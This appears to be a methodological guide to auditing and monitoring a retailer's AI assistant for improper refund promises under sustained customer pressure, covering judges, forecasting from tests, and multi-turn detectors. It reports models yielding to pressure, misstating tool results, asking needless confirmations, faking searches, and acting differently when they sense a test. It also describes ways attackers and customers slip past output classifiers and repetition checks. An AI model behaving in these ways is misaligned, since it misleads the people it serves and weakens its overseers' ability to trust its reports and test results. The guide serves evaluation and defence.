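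Here the risk is highest at the third and fourth replies, so the retailer should read those failures first. It can also make a separate table for each level of insistence. *Time-To-Inconsistency* (2025) compared groups of conversations this way and found that those with the most accumulated drift typically lasted about four rounds before failing, while those with the least lasted about eight.

### Measure repeated tries and recovery

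A customer can also close the chat and start again. The retailer should use each scenario's repeated runs to estimate its chance of a failure within k attempts, then average those estimates across scenarios. Applying the repeated-attempt formula to an overall average can mislead. Suppose one scenario fails in two of its ten runs. There are 252 ways to choose five of those runs, and 56 of them include neither failure, so a customer who tries five times has about a 78% chance of getting the promise at least once. Ten runs give only a rough estimate for a single scenario, so the average across scenarios is more dependable.

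The audit should also test whether the assistant recovers after a partial concession, such as "I may be able to make an exception for you". The tester then asks a neutral question, "So will I get my money back?" The assistant recovers if it states the policy correctly and withdraws the concession. The *recovery rate* is the share of partial concessions from which the assistant recovers.

An assistant may be less likely to correct a mistake that pressure caused. In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026), the model Kimi corrected itself after a neutral prompt in 62% of cases overall, but in only 20% when an employee's pressure about costs had led it to break the rule. In another test, DeepSeek withstood a manager's order 25% of the time with no earlier pressure, and 95% of the time if it had already resisted a manager once. Refusing once may make a model more likely to refuse again, but some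 of the difference could arise because the runs that passed the first round were firmer from the start.

Asking the assistant to disregard the earlier conversation may not be enough to undo the effect of pressure. In *Reset Is Not Recovery*, Shnaidman (2026) had a simulated user argue for wrong answers, then tested several ways of restoring normal behaviour across 14 combinations of seven small open-weight models and two sets of factual questions. Having the user admit to being wrong, warning the model about the pressure in a system instruction, and making the model verify its answer each worked in only two or three combinations. Replacing the conversation with a neutral summary worked in 11, and removing the pressure from the history entirely worked in all 14.

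Trusted evidence also raised accuracy from 37% to 93%, even with the whole argument still in the history. This is probably close to a best case, because the evidence came from the benchmark itself. The retailer could do the equivalent by inserting the order date and refund policy just before the assistant replies. The audit can compare that remedy with a neutral summary, which would have to keep any relevant facts the customer supplied.

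### Check the judge against people

Before relying on a model as judge, the retailer should have people label a sample of the same conversations. Ideally, two people label each conversation separately, because frequent disagreement suggests the rule is still unclear. In Microsoft's own checks of ASSERT, model judges typically agreed with people 80% to 90% of the time, and people agreed with each other about 90% of the time.

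Overall agreement is not very informative when failures are rare. If 3% of conversations contain an improper promise, a judge that never flags anything will agree with people 97% of the time. The retailer needs to measure *sensitivity* (the share of real failures that the judge flags) and *specificity* (the share of acceptable conversations that it passes) separately.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use these figures to correct the observed failure rate:

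true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose the judge flags 6% of conversations, with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 97%. The corrected failure rate is (0.06 + 0.97 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.97 − 1) = 0.03 / 0.87, or about 3.4%. Out of 1,000 conversations, roughly 34 contain a real failure, and the judge catches 31 of them. It also flags 29 of the other 966, so nearly half of its 60 flags are false alarms.

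The correction's accuracy depends on the human labels. If people had labelled 100 conversations with improper promises and 200 without, Lee and colleagues' formula would give a 95% range from 0% to 6.4%. With 1,000 acceptable conversations instead of 200, the range would narrow to between 1.5% and 5.7%. Most of the labelling effort here should go into acceptable conversations, because when failures are rare, a small error in the estimate of specificity has a large effect on the corrected rate.

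With only 60 flags, it is simpler for a person to read them all. If 31 are real failures, dividing by the judge's sensitivity of 0.90 gives an estimated total of about 34. Reading the flags removes the false alarms, but the estimate still depends on how many failures the judge misses.

The judge's sensitivity and specificity must apply to the same unit as the failure rate. A judge that correctly passes 97% of acceptable *replies* would wrongly flag about 26% of acceptable ten-reply *conversations* if its errors were independent (1 − 0.97^10). These false alarms would also make first failures appear too early in the survival table, so a person should check the flagged failures before anyone calculates the risks.

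The retailer also has to repeat the human check when it changes the assistant's model. Suppose a new model writes more warmly, and the judge misclassifies some of its sympathetic replies as promises. If specificity drops to 94% while the true failure rate stays at 3.4%, the judge will flag 8.9% of conversations. Correcting that figure with the old specificity gives 6.8%, so the failure rate would appear to have doubled.

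*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a real case of this kind of error, in which a correction shared between two models gave a confident result in favour of the wrong one. Fiedler recommends reporting the judge's sensitivity plus specificity minus one, which is 0 for a judge no better than chance and 1 for a perfect judge. On one set of biology questions, the same judge scored 0.09 on one model's answers and 0.38 on another's. With scores that low, the retailer should find a better judge or use human labels.

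### When no conversation fails

Suppose the retailer fixes the problems, repeats the 300 conversations and finds no improper promises. The true failure rate could still be as high as 1%. If the rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent conversations is (1 − p)^n. Setting this chance to 5% gives p of about 3/n, a shortcut known as the *rule of three*. With n = 300, the upper limit is 1%, or 1,000 failures in 100,000 conversations like those in the test. If the judge catches only 90% of failures, the limit rises to 1.1%. The retailer would need about 3,000 conversations without a failure to bring the limit down to 0.1%.

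These 300 conversations are not fully independent, because they are ten runs each of 30 scenarios. In the extreme case, where all ten runs of a scenario always end the same way, there are only 30 independent results and the upper limit is almost 10%. Once the retailer has run each scenario several times, it usually learns more from new scenarios than from further repeats.

Even thousands of clean conversations can't rule out an untried message that would succeed. In *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (*IEEE Security & Privacy*, 2026), NIST scientist Apostol Vassilev argues that such a message always exists. The argument builds on Kurt Gödel's 1931 incompleteness theorem, which showed that no fixed set of mathematical rules can prove every true statement.

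The proof starts with the set of all prompts that a policy forbids. Vassilev points out that this set is infinite, since anyone can lengthen a forbidden prompt by adding harmless text. For any large number n, there are only finitely many programs of n bits or fewer, and each outputs at most one prompt. The statement "every program that outputs this prompt is longer than n bits" is therefore true of infinitely many forbidden prompts.

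Suppose the guardrails could prove the statement for one of these prompts. A program could then search through the forbidden prompts and all possible proofs, and output the first prompt for which it finds a valid proof. The program consists of some fixed instructions plus the number n, which takes only about log₂ n bits to write down. If n is large enough, the whole program is much shorter than n bits. But it outputs a prompt that, according to the proof, no program that short can output. This is a contradiction, so the guardrails can never prove the statement.

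Vassilev's proof does not establish the paper's conclusion that some adversarial prompts will get past any policy. It shows that guardrails can't prove certain facts about the length of programs, but a filter doesn't need to prove such facts to block a message. The theorem also applies to a filter that blocks everything, and that filter lets no forbidden prompt through.

The conclusion may still be true of assistants that answer freely. Vassilev also makes a less formal argument that people can disguise a forbidden request in practically limitless ways, for example through role play, ambiguity or politeness. The many successful attacks on commercial models support that argument better than the theorem does. *Impossibility Results in AI* (Brcic and Yampolskiy, 2021) reviews theorems of this general kind and finds that some rest on implicit assumptions that limit where they apply. It concludes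 that results based on deduction rule out 100% guarantees of security.

The lack of a guarantee changes little for an audit, because a finite number of tests could never have provided one. The theorem gives no failure rate, so the retailer can't use it to work out whether its assistant will fail once in 50 conversations or once in a million. It also doesn't rule out reliable protection for a narrow task. If the retailer's software allowed only prewritten messages about refunds, and sent a promise of a refund only when the order qualified, nothing the customer wrote could produce an improper promise.

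Vassilev's practical advice does not depend on the proof. As NIST summarises it, organisations should keep searching for new attacks, update their guardrails when they find one, and limit the damage when an attack succeeds. The aim is to make attacks require more resources than attackers have. That could deter someone seeking a refund on one coat, who is unlikely to spend a week on it, but it doesn't help with customers who get an improper promise simply by complaining.

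### Decide what should hold up a release

An audit report should identify the configuration tested and give the number of scenarios, runs and failures, as well as the judge's error rates. It should also state the maximum number of replies and whether the simulated customer could start again, because Zhang and colleagues found that such limits and the choice of judge substantially change the measured success rate. "56 of 300 conversations failed, across 30 scenarios, with up to ten replies and no restarts" is much more informative than "81% safe".

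Conley and Chang propose three rules for using such results. The first is to report the attack success rate for each strategy separately with every model release. This is sensible because an average can hide a serious weakness to one kind of pressure. But splitting the results leaves fewer attacks per strategy, which widens the margin of error. With 90 independent attacks and a 25% success rate, the margin is about nine percentage points, so each rate needs to be reported with its sample size.

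The second rule is the three-point threshold for holding a release. It covers only techniques and content types from the *single-turn* tests, so a new version could become much less resistant in long conversations without triggering it. That is odd in a study that warns against relying on single prompts. The retailer should also apply a threshold to its multi-turn results.

A three-point change is also too small for most audits to detect. Suppose the retailer runs 200 conversations in each of six groups, and the true failure rate stays at 6%. Each group has about a 9% chance of appearing more than three points worse, and there is around a 40% chance that at least one will. The retailer would need about 1,200 conversations per version in each group to reliably detect a real rise from 6% to 9%. A smaller company could run more tests when it sees a three-point rise, and hold the release only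 if the rise persists.

The third rule calls for a manual review of any model whose single-turn and multi-turn rates differ by more than 15 points in either direction. It flags eight of the 15 models in Cisco's study, including three that did better in conversation. One of those three, Nova 2 Lite, was the most resistant of all 15 in conversation. The rule doesn't flag Claude Opus 4.6, which gave way in conversation about twice as often as Nova 2 Lite, because its two rates are closer together. It also wouldn't flag a model that failed 60% of the time on both tests.

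A large gap can still deserve attention when the assistant gives way less often in conversations than to single prompts, since Nova 2 Lite gave way to a third of the single prompts. But the gap measures inconsistency rather than risk, so the retailer would do better to set a maximum for each rate and use the gap only to decide which transcripts to read first.

The company deploying the assistant should repeat the full audit whenever the model, reasoning mode, system prompt or filters change, and run a smaller set of conversations after minor edits. It should hide some scenarios from the people who write the system prompt. Otherwise they may fix only the complaints in the test, such as the one about the 45-day-old coat, while the assistant still gives in to a customer with a similar complaint about boots.

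## How to estimate behaviour in real use from limited tests

In the example audit, the assistant made an improper promise in 56 of 300 conversations, or 19%. The retailer's managers can't predict next month's number of improper promises from the audit alone, because most of its simulated customers kept pushing for something the policy forbids, while many real customers only want to know where their parcel is.

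A forecast also needs figures from ordinary traffic. Suppose the assistant handles 10,000 conversations a month. In 2% of them a customer pushes for an improper refund, and the assistant gives way as often as it did in the audit. In the rest, it accidentally makes an improper promise once in every 1,000 conversations. The retailer should then expect about 38 improper promises a month to customers who push and 10 to everyone else. If only 0.5% of customers push, the total drops from 48 to about 19, although the audit result is the same.

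Results on hard tests can even move in the opposite direction from behaviour in real use. On OpenAI's set of difficult prompts, GPT-5.1 helped with violent wrongdoing in 4.1% of answers, compared with 1.8% for GPT-5. In real ChatGPT conversations, such answers fell from 35 to 20 per 100,000 replies. These figures come from Williams, Sheahan and colleagues' *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, an OpenAI study of a method that tests new models on ordinary conversations.

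### Replaying real conversations with a new model

OpenAI's *Deployment Simulation* method starts from conversations that people had with an earlier model, after software has removed identifying details. In each conversation, the researchers pick one of the user's messages at random and delete everything after it. The new model then writes the next reply, and a judge model labels it. If 25 of 100,000 new replies contain hateful content, the researchers forecast the same rate after release. They can check the forecast later by running the same judge on the new model's real replies.

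A random sample contains easy and difficult messages in their natural proportions, so researchers don't have to guess how many users are persistent. They can also search the new replies for misbehaviour they had not thought of. Such a search would have caught a behaviour that appeared with GPT-5.1, which used its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had looked something up. This is only weak evidence that the search would find other misbehaviour, because it is a single example and the behaviour was fairly common.

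Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million conversations with the reasoning versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, from August 2025 to March 2026. They tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour. They left out ChatGPT Enterprise and everything sent through OpenAI's API, which deployers use to reach its models, so the data include no conversations with shop assistants like the retailer's.

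The researchers compared their method, Deployment Simulation, with OpenAI's difficult prompts, which are real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. They focused on cases where the real rate of a behaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. Deployment Simulation correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall in 92% of these cases, compared with 54% for the difficult prompts.

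Those percentages represent 12 and 7 out of only 13 cases, spread over three changes of model. Three of the difficult prompts' six misses concerned extremist content. None of the models had given an unsafe answer to those prompts, so the test could not show a change in either direction. Without these three cases, the simulation scores 9 out of 10 and the difficult prompts 7 out of 10. If we include behaviours that changed by less than a factor of 1.5, the scores are 20 and 16 out of 27. The simulation still does better, but by a smaller margin than in the headline figures, and a developer can't know before release which behaviours will change a lot.

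The simulation also predicts the rate itself. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) puts the median error at a factor of 1.5. If the true rate is 10 in 100,000, a forecast with that error would be either 15 or about 7 in 100,000.

### A simpler forecast that is hard to beat

For GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues fixed their predictions before they knew the outcomes. They registered a first set on 6 March 2026, before the model's release, then made the simulation more realistic and registered a revised set on 20 April. The model was in use by then, but nobody on the team had looked at the results they were trying to predict.

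A simpler method is to assume that GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as GPT-5.2. Deployment Simulation scored better than this method for 11 of the 20 behaviours, but its average score was no better. The table shows some of its best and worst forecasts, as rates per 100,000 replies.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2 in real use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in real use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65 | 198 | 207 |
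| Asking for needless confirmation | 45 | 23 | 18 |
| Hateful content | 18 | 25 | 39 |
| Presenting facts as true despite reasoning that they are not | 268 | 127 | 322 |
| Using the browser as a calculator while appearing to search | 11 | 1.7 | 35 |

The simulation correctly predicted that false statements about tools would triple, which a forecast based on the old rate would have missed. It also predicted that the calculator habit would nearly disappear, but the real rate was 21 times the forecast. The simulation came closer than the old rate for 8 of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and for only 3 of the other 9.

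For a minor update, the retailer may therefore do just as well without a simulation, by assuming that last month's rate of improper promises will continue. A simulation is more useful when the new model is very different, or when the retailer is choosing between two models it has not used.

The rate of a behaviour can also change from month to month. Williams and colleagues found that rates typically varied more during one model's time in use than between one model and the next, though OpenAI also changed system prompts and other settings during those periods. A retailer might see more refund disputes in January, when people return Christmas presents, so replaying November's conversations could understate the problem. The researchers suggest using the most recent conversations available.

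OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (December 2026) lists Deployment Simulation alongside fixed tests and adversarial audits. The retailer likewise needs its audit even if it also runs a replay, because a random sample may contain very few determined customers.

### Making the replay realistic

To find out where the errors came from, the researchers had GPT-5.4 answer again in conversations it had already had with real users. The users' messages were the same, so any systematic difference in the results had to come from how the researchers ran the model. This was the main source of the largest errors. Without it, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect they generated the replies with different software from ChatGPT's, and they have since fixed this.

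The retailer's replay could also go wrong if the assistant looks up live orders, because they will have aged since the conversation, as test orders do in an audit. The retailer should save the order record as it stood during the conversation and give the assistant that version in the replay.

OpenAI tried a more elaborate method for coding assistants, whose work can depend on hundreds of calls to outside tools. One language model imitated the tools' responses, and a second model tried to tell the simulated sessions from real ones. At first, the second model mistook the simulated session for the real one only 11.6% of the time. OpenAI then gave the imitating model the results from the original session, the code as it stood at the time, examples of past responses and read-only access to live services. The error rate rose to 49.5%, about what guessing would produce.

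### Why one new reply is not enough to test persistence

Deployment Simulation has a serious limitation for a company worried about sustained pressure. The new model writes only one reply, in a conversation where the old model wrote all the earlier replies and the user was responding to the old model. The replay can show what the new model would do at the fifth reply if the old model had written the first four, but in real use the new model will have written all five.

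Suppose the retailer's old assistant never hinted at an exception. The new one has a 4% chance of hinting in each reply. Each reply has a 1% chance of containing an improper promise before any hint, and a 20% chance after one. Every history in the replay contains only the old assistant's firm refusals, so the retailer measures a risk of 1% per reply, or about 10% over ten replies. In real conversations, the new assistant's hints would remain in the history, and the true risk over ten replies would be about 27%.

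A replay may instead make the new assistant look worse than it is if the old one often hinted at exceptions, because those hints stay in the conversation. Customers in the old conversations may also not have argued for long enough. When the old assistant gave in at the third reply, the customer had no reason to keep arguing, so the replay can't test the new assistant on a longer dispute.

Williams and colleagues report that simulating several replies did not meaningfully improve their estimates in preliminary experiments. But they were forecasting averages for ordinary ChatGPT use, where long disputes may be uncommon. Salmani and Lewis measured a decline over long conversations, so the retailer has reason to check whether simulating several replies improves its own estimates.

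One way to do this is to take the opening of a real refund dispute and have a simulated customer continue it with the new assistant for another five or ten replies. This lets the new assistant build up its own history, but the result depends on how realistic the simulated customer is. Another improvement, which takes less work, is to have the judge label hints as well as promises. In the example above, the retailer would then see that 4% of replies contained hints and know that the 1% promise rate was probably too reassuring.

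A replay gives a rate per reply, which the retailer has to convert into a rate per conversation. If 40 in 100,000 replies contain an improper promise and conversations average five replies, up to 200 in 100,000 conversations could contain one.

### Starting without any conversations

A company launching its first assistant has no logs to replay. Williams and colleagues tested WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, as a substitute. Its users got free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in return for letting researchers publish their anonymised chats. The OpenAI team had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each write a new final reply for 100,000 of these conversations.

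Forecasts from WildChat missed the real ChatGPT rates by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private conversations. The WildChat forecasts correctly identified which of two models would misbehave less 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. That is surprisingly good, given that the WildChat conversations were with much older models. However, those were ChatGPT's own models, so WildChat may predict ChatGPT's behaviour better than that of other companies' products.

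A retailer could use WildChat to compare general habits of two models, such as how often each invents facts. It would learn little about refund promises, because a general collection of chats is unlikely to contain many disputes with a shop. Any old chats the retailer has between customers and human support staff would probably make better openings for test conversations, once it has removed personal details. Nobody has shown how accurate such forecasts would be, and customers may argue differently with a machine than with a person.

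### Extrapolating to failures too rare to appear in a test

A replay can find only failures common enough to turn up in the sample. OpenAI says its experiments could not be expected to measure behaviours that occur in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. In the Anthropic-led study *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones, Tong and colleagues try to use a much smaller test to estimate how often such failures occur.

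The method starts with the *elicitation probability* of a message, the chance that the model's reply will show the unwanted behaviour. If the retailer's assistant would promise a refund in 3 out of every 1,000 replies to the same complaint, that complaint has an elicitation probability of 0.3%. Measuring this probability distinguishes between two complaints that both get a correct refusal in a test, even though one is a thousand times more likely to elicit a refund promise.

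Feng and colleagues extrapolated from a few attempts at each request to many attempts. Jones and colleagues extrapolate from a few different requests to many. Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one message in n exceeds. It is roughly the risk of the worst message the retailer should expect among n messages. The researchers assume that, for large n,

Q(n) = exp(−C × n^(−k))

where C and k are positive constants. Taking logarithms twice turns this into a straight line:

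ln(−ln Q(n)) = ln C − k × ln n

The researchers fit the line to the ten riskiest messages in the test and extend it to larger values of n. The assumption behind this comes from extreme value theory, a branch of statistics that engineers also use to estimate the height of rare floods. The theory shows that the largest values from many kinds of data follow one of three patterns. It does not prove that language models follow the pattern assumed here, so the researchers had to check their forecasts against larger samples.

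In a hypothetical test of 1,000 complaints, the retailer finds that one in 100 has an elicitation probability above 0.1% and one in 1,000 has an elicitation probability above 1%. For simplicity, this example fits the line to two points instead of ten. As n rises from 100 to 1,000, −ln Q(n) falls from 6.91 to 4.61, so on this line each tenfold increase in n multiplies −ln Q(n) by two-thirds.

| Number of messages (n) | −ln Q(n) | Expected risk of the worst message, Q(n) | Source |
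|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6.91 | 0.1% | Test |
| 1,000 | 4.61 | 1% | Test |
| 10,000 | 3.07 | 4.6% | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 2.05 | 13% | Forecast |

The retailer should therefore expect about a 13% chance that at least one of 100,000 complaints will get an improper promise, even though nothing in the test exceeded a few per cent.

Small risks matter as well as the worst message, because they add up. If 100,000 messages each have a one in 100,000 chance of getting an improper promise, the chance of at least one such promise is about 63%. Jones and colleagues also forecast this overall risk, by combining measured probabilities with extrapolated ones.

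### How far to trust the extrapolation

Jones and colleagues tested the method mainly on requests, written by another model, for dangerous chemical and biological information. They used between 100 and 1,000 requests to predict the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true figure 72% of the time. It was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical model. Forecasts that are too low are more dangerous than those that are too high because they make a system look safer than it is.

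A factor of ten is a wide margin, since applied to the 13% in the example it would allow anything from 1.3% to 100%. But these experiments measured the chance of a model producing one exact sentence, which is often tiny, so a large relative error could correspond to a very small difference in risk. In a smaller experiment closer to real use, the researchers sampled complete replies from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a key piece of information. The typical error for the worst request was a factor of about 1.5. In 75% of cases, the forecasts also correctly predicted whether the worst request would succeed more than half the time.

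The method assumes that the test messages come from the same mix as the real ones and that users don't adapt to the model's replies. Persistent customers break the second assumption. The forecast covers many more customers each sending a complaint, but not one customer who learns from a refusal and tries a better argument.

The retailer could try treating each scenario, including all its follow-up messages, as a single item and measuring how often it ends in an improper promise. Jones and colleagues did not test this, and the example audit is far too small for it. With 30 scenarios, the ten riskiest would be a third of the set, so the line would describe fairly typical scenarios instead of extreme ones.

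Measuring small probabilities also takes many replies. A tester would need about 10,000 replies to the same message, on average, to see a one in 10,000 failure once. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sample instead from a deliberately unsafe version of the model, made by altering its internal activity, and then correct for the change. If a harmful reply is 200 times as likely from the unsafe version as from the original, it counts as 1/200 of a failure. This method, called *importance sampling*, needed 10 to 20 times fewer replies. It requires access to the model's internals, so a retailer that buys access to a closed model would have to rely on the provider to do it.

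Angell and colleagues also found that modest rewording can change a message's risk by several orders of magnitude, so the retailer shouldn't treat one version of a complaint as representative of all the ways customers might phrase it. To account for this, the researchers used estimates for a set of messages to forecast the average and worst risk of untested messages, as Jones and colleagues had done with cruder measures of risk.

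Testing one reply per request can miss many failures. When the researchers took one reply to each harmful request, Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. After 10,000 replies to each, it had answered 74% harmfully at least once. With this many replies, even rare mistakes by the judge can greatly inflate the failure rate. If a judge wrongly flagged one harmless reply in 10,000, about 63% of requests would appear to have failed even if the model never gave a harmful reply. The judge probably wasn't that inaccurate overall, since it flagged only 18% of requests for another model in the same test, but a person should still check the rare failures before anyone uses them in a forecast.

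### When a model can tell that it is in a test

All these estimates assume that the model behaves the same way in tests as with customers. If a model is more careful when it suspects it is being tested, the measured failure rate will be too low. OpenAI acknowledged in research on how models reason about oversight that this evaluation awareness had already influenced the results of some alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend.

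Williams and colleagues measured how easily GPT-5.2 could tell tests from real use. They gave conversations to a separate copy of the model and asked whether each one was a test. They also searched the model's written reasoning from the original conversations for signs that it suspected a test.

| Measure | Real conversations | Deployment Simulation | Standard tests and benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
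| A separate copy of GPT-5.2 identifies the conversation as a test | 5.4% | 5.1% | 99–100% |
| The reasoning mentions being in an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 0–27% |
| The reasoning discusses oversight more generally | 0.12% | 0.08% | 0.8–76% |

GPT-5.2 could identify nearly every benchmark as a test, often from clues such as exam-style questions. It also mistook some real conversations for tests, mostly when users were trying out its abilities or wanted help with schoolwork. It took simulated conversations for tests about as often as real ones, which is a strong point in the method's favour. However, GPT-5.2 was continuing its own earlier conversations. A new model would be reading replies in another model's style, and might find the simulated conversations easier to recognise.

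A model may recognise a test when asked but not think about being tested unprompted. When asked, a separate copy of the model recognised all the programming tasks in SWE-Bench as tests, but the original model never mentioned being in an alignment test while working on them.

Awareness of being tested also appears to affect behaviour in some newer models. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites Anthropic's own audits, in which a judge linked internal signs of test awareness to a concrete choice in 43% of transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2 and 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no indication of whether those choices made the model look safer or less safe, or by how much.

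Tests can also make a model look worse than it is in real use. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models' decisions in safety tests with similar decisions in real use, on long tasks where the model met a warning, restriction or obstacle. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was measuring shifted the results substantially, with correct and incorrect descriptions having opposite effects. A model that wrongly guesses what the tester wants may therefore fail a test even though it would behave acceptably in a similar situation in real use.

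The retailer can't correct its failure rate with a standard adjustment, because it doesn't know which way its test is biased. But it can mix test conversations with real ones and ask a separate copy of the model to pick out the tests. If the copy identifies them much more often than chance, the simulated customers need to be more realistic. The retailer can then follow Hsu and Arnesen by comparing how the assistant handles similar refund disputes in the test and in real use, with the same judge for both.

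## What monitoring of live conversations has to record and detect

To compare the assistant's behaviour in tests and in real use, the retailer needs a record of what the assistant told real customers. If a customer complains that on 3 March the assistant promised to refund a 45-day-old coat, sending the same messages again won't settle the complaint, because replies vary. The retailer needs the original text and enough context to explain it.

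### What the log must hold

| What to record | What the retailer can't find out without it |
|---|---|
| Every message as the customer saw it, with the time | Whether the assistant made the promise at all |
| The text the model received, including any cuts to the history | Whether the model still had its earlier refusal as input |
| The configuration version | Which prompt, model or setting was running, and which other customers had the same one |
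| Retrieved documents and order records, as they stood at the time | Whether the model misread the policy or received the wrong one |
| Filter decisions, and which text each filter checked | Whether a filter missed the promise, only reported it or never received it |
| Any handover to staff, with the reason and the staff member's messages | Whether the assistant or a person made the promise |

The text a customer sees can differ from the text the model receives or produces. If the software cuts an early refusal to save space, the customer may see the assistant contradict a refusal that the model no longer had in its input. If an output filter replaces a reply, the model's original output may contain a promise that the customer never read.

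As in a replay, the retailer needs saved copies of documents and order records, not links to the current versions. If a manager approves an exception the day after the chat, anyone who opens the order later will think the assistant's promise was correct at the time.

These records are usually spread across several systems. The cloud host logs calls to the model, the chat software stores the visible messages, a vendor may hold the filter decisions, and a help-desk system stores staff replies. Rao and colleagues list logging across distributed infrastructure as one of the difficulties of monitoring. The retailer can avoid much of this difficulty by using the same conversation tag in every system, not only on calls to the model.

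### From a new message to an alert

A log helps after a complaint. To stop a promise before the customer reads it, a program has to follow the conversation as it happens:

1. The customer's message arrives, and the software adds it to the stored conversation.
2. The model writes a reply, which the software holds back.
3. A detector scores the reply together with the messages before it.
4. The software combines this score with the scores from earlier turns.
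5. If the result crosses a threshold, the software takes a response agreed in advance. Otherwise it shows the reply.
6. Staff later read some of the alerts, and some conversations that raised none, to find out how often the detector is wrong.

Holding back each reply until it has been checked makes the customer wait. A retailer can instead score conversations overnight, which is cheaper and allows a slower, better detector, but by then the customer has already read any promise the assistant made.

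### Scoring one message or the whole conversation

Like a filter, a detector that reads only the latest message can miss problems that depend on earlier ones. "Yes, that's right" may be an improper promise if the customer has just asked, "So you'll send back my £120?" *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the same weakness in an earlier Anthropic system that checked replies without the question. Attackers told the model to give dangerous chemicals innocent names, so the output looked harmless. The newer system reads each reply in its conversation. Testers found 2 serious weaknesses in 226,000 attempts on a version of the newer system, and 13 in 695,000 attempts on the older one. That is about half the rate, though two cases are too few for a precise comparison.

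*Jailbreak Detection on Large Language Models via Contrastive Prototype Structures* (2026) isolates the effect of history better, by running one detector twice on the same recorded conversations. When the detector scored each user message alone, it flagged 51% of harmless conversations and missed 6.3% of harmful ones. Including the user's earlier messages lowered those figures to 22% and 4.2%. A 22% false-alarm rate would still be too high for a shop to use the detector. In *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?* (2026), a method that scored single turns did no better than guessing on multi-turn attacks that had succeeded.

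Giving a detector the conversation history doesn't always help. In *Conf-Guard*, Zhang, Hwang and Loaiza-Ganem (2026) ran Meta's Llama Guard 3 with and without the history, each time allowing the detector to stop 5% of harmless conversations. With the history, it missed 73% of one set of attacks written by a language model, up from 48% without it. The history made little difference on attacks written by people.

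Hu, Salih and colleagues (2026) trained a detector to use a conversation's history (*Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations*). One network summarises each message separately, and a second compares the summaries and can also use individual words from the messages. On 14,038 conversations, the detector caught 92.1% of the attacks and flagged 2.8% of the harmless conversations. When the researchers replaced the second network with a plain average of the summaries, detection fell to 76% and false alarms rose to 4.6%. The order of the messages and the relations between them evidently carry information that an average loses.

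This detector reads only the latest 24 messages, so a customer can push an early refusal out of range by prolonging the conversation. It also leaves out the assistant's newest reply. It estimates whether the customer is mounting an attack, but the retailer needs a separate check on the reply to detect whether the assistant has just promised a refund.

Anyone choosing a detector should also ask how long the harmless conversations in its test were. Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik (2026), in *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, found that in one public collection every gradual attack had three user messages and every harmless conversation had one, so a program that only counted messages would classify them all correctly.

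### Adding up risk over turns

The obvious way to combine scores is to average them, but an average doesn't rise when a customer persists. If every message scores 0.3, the average is 0.3 after two messages and after twenty. Corll (2026), in *Peak + Accumulation*, proposes adding instead:

score = highest message score + 0.45 × share of messages that match a suspicious pattern + 0.15 × (number of different pattern types − 1)

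The software blocks the request at 0.7. There are extra points for scores that keep rising and for repeated wording.

Claims of someone else's permission, such as "your manager said it was OK", count for 0.3. If one message in four makes such a claim, the score is 0.3 + 0.45 × 0.25 = 0.41, and the chat continues. If all four do, in different words, the score is 0.3 + 0.45 = 0.75, and the software blocks the chat. It would also block an honest customer who really had the manager's permission.

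Even one harmless message makes the formula less sensitive. If the customer opens with a question about delivery, four claims in five messages score only 0.66, and it takes eight claims to reach 0.7.

Corll's formula caught 90.8% of 588 attack conversations and flagged 1.2% of 10,066 harmless ones. Nearly all the attacks consisted of sentences Corll had extracted from an older collection because they matched the formula's pattern types, so 90.8% is probably close to a best case. The formula caught no attacks in two other collections, where attackers used innocuous language or social persuasion.

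### Spotting the same refused request

Corll's program also looks for customers who keep sending nearly the same message. It splits each message into overlapping groups of three words, then divides the number of groups that two messages share by the number of distinct groups in the two messages combined. If the result exceeds 0.5 for three pairs of messages in a row, the score rises by 0.7, enough to block the chat.

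This test is easy to escape by accident. A 20-word message has 18 such groups. Changing one word in the middle alters three of them, which leaves 15 shared out of 21, or 0.71. Changing two words some distance apart leaves 12 out of 24, which is exactly 0.5 and no longer counts. The program also skips messages of fewer than 20 tokens (words or pieces of words), so a customer could repeat "I want my money back" any number of times without triggering it.

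Mishra and colleagues track how a conversation changes rather than its wording. They describe five ways acceptable messages can add up to harm: splitting a forbidden task into parts, wearing down refusals, collecting small disclosures, drifting from the original purpose, and planting misleading instructions in the history. Their system measures how far the topic has moved, how much sensitive information has accumulated, and whether refusals are becoming rarer. The customer with the coat never changes the subject, so measuring topic movement would miss the problem. A drop in refusals is more relevant, but it may show up only after the assistant has given in.

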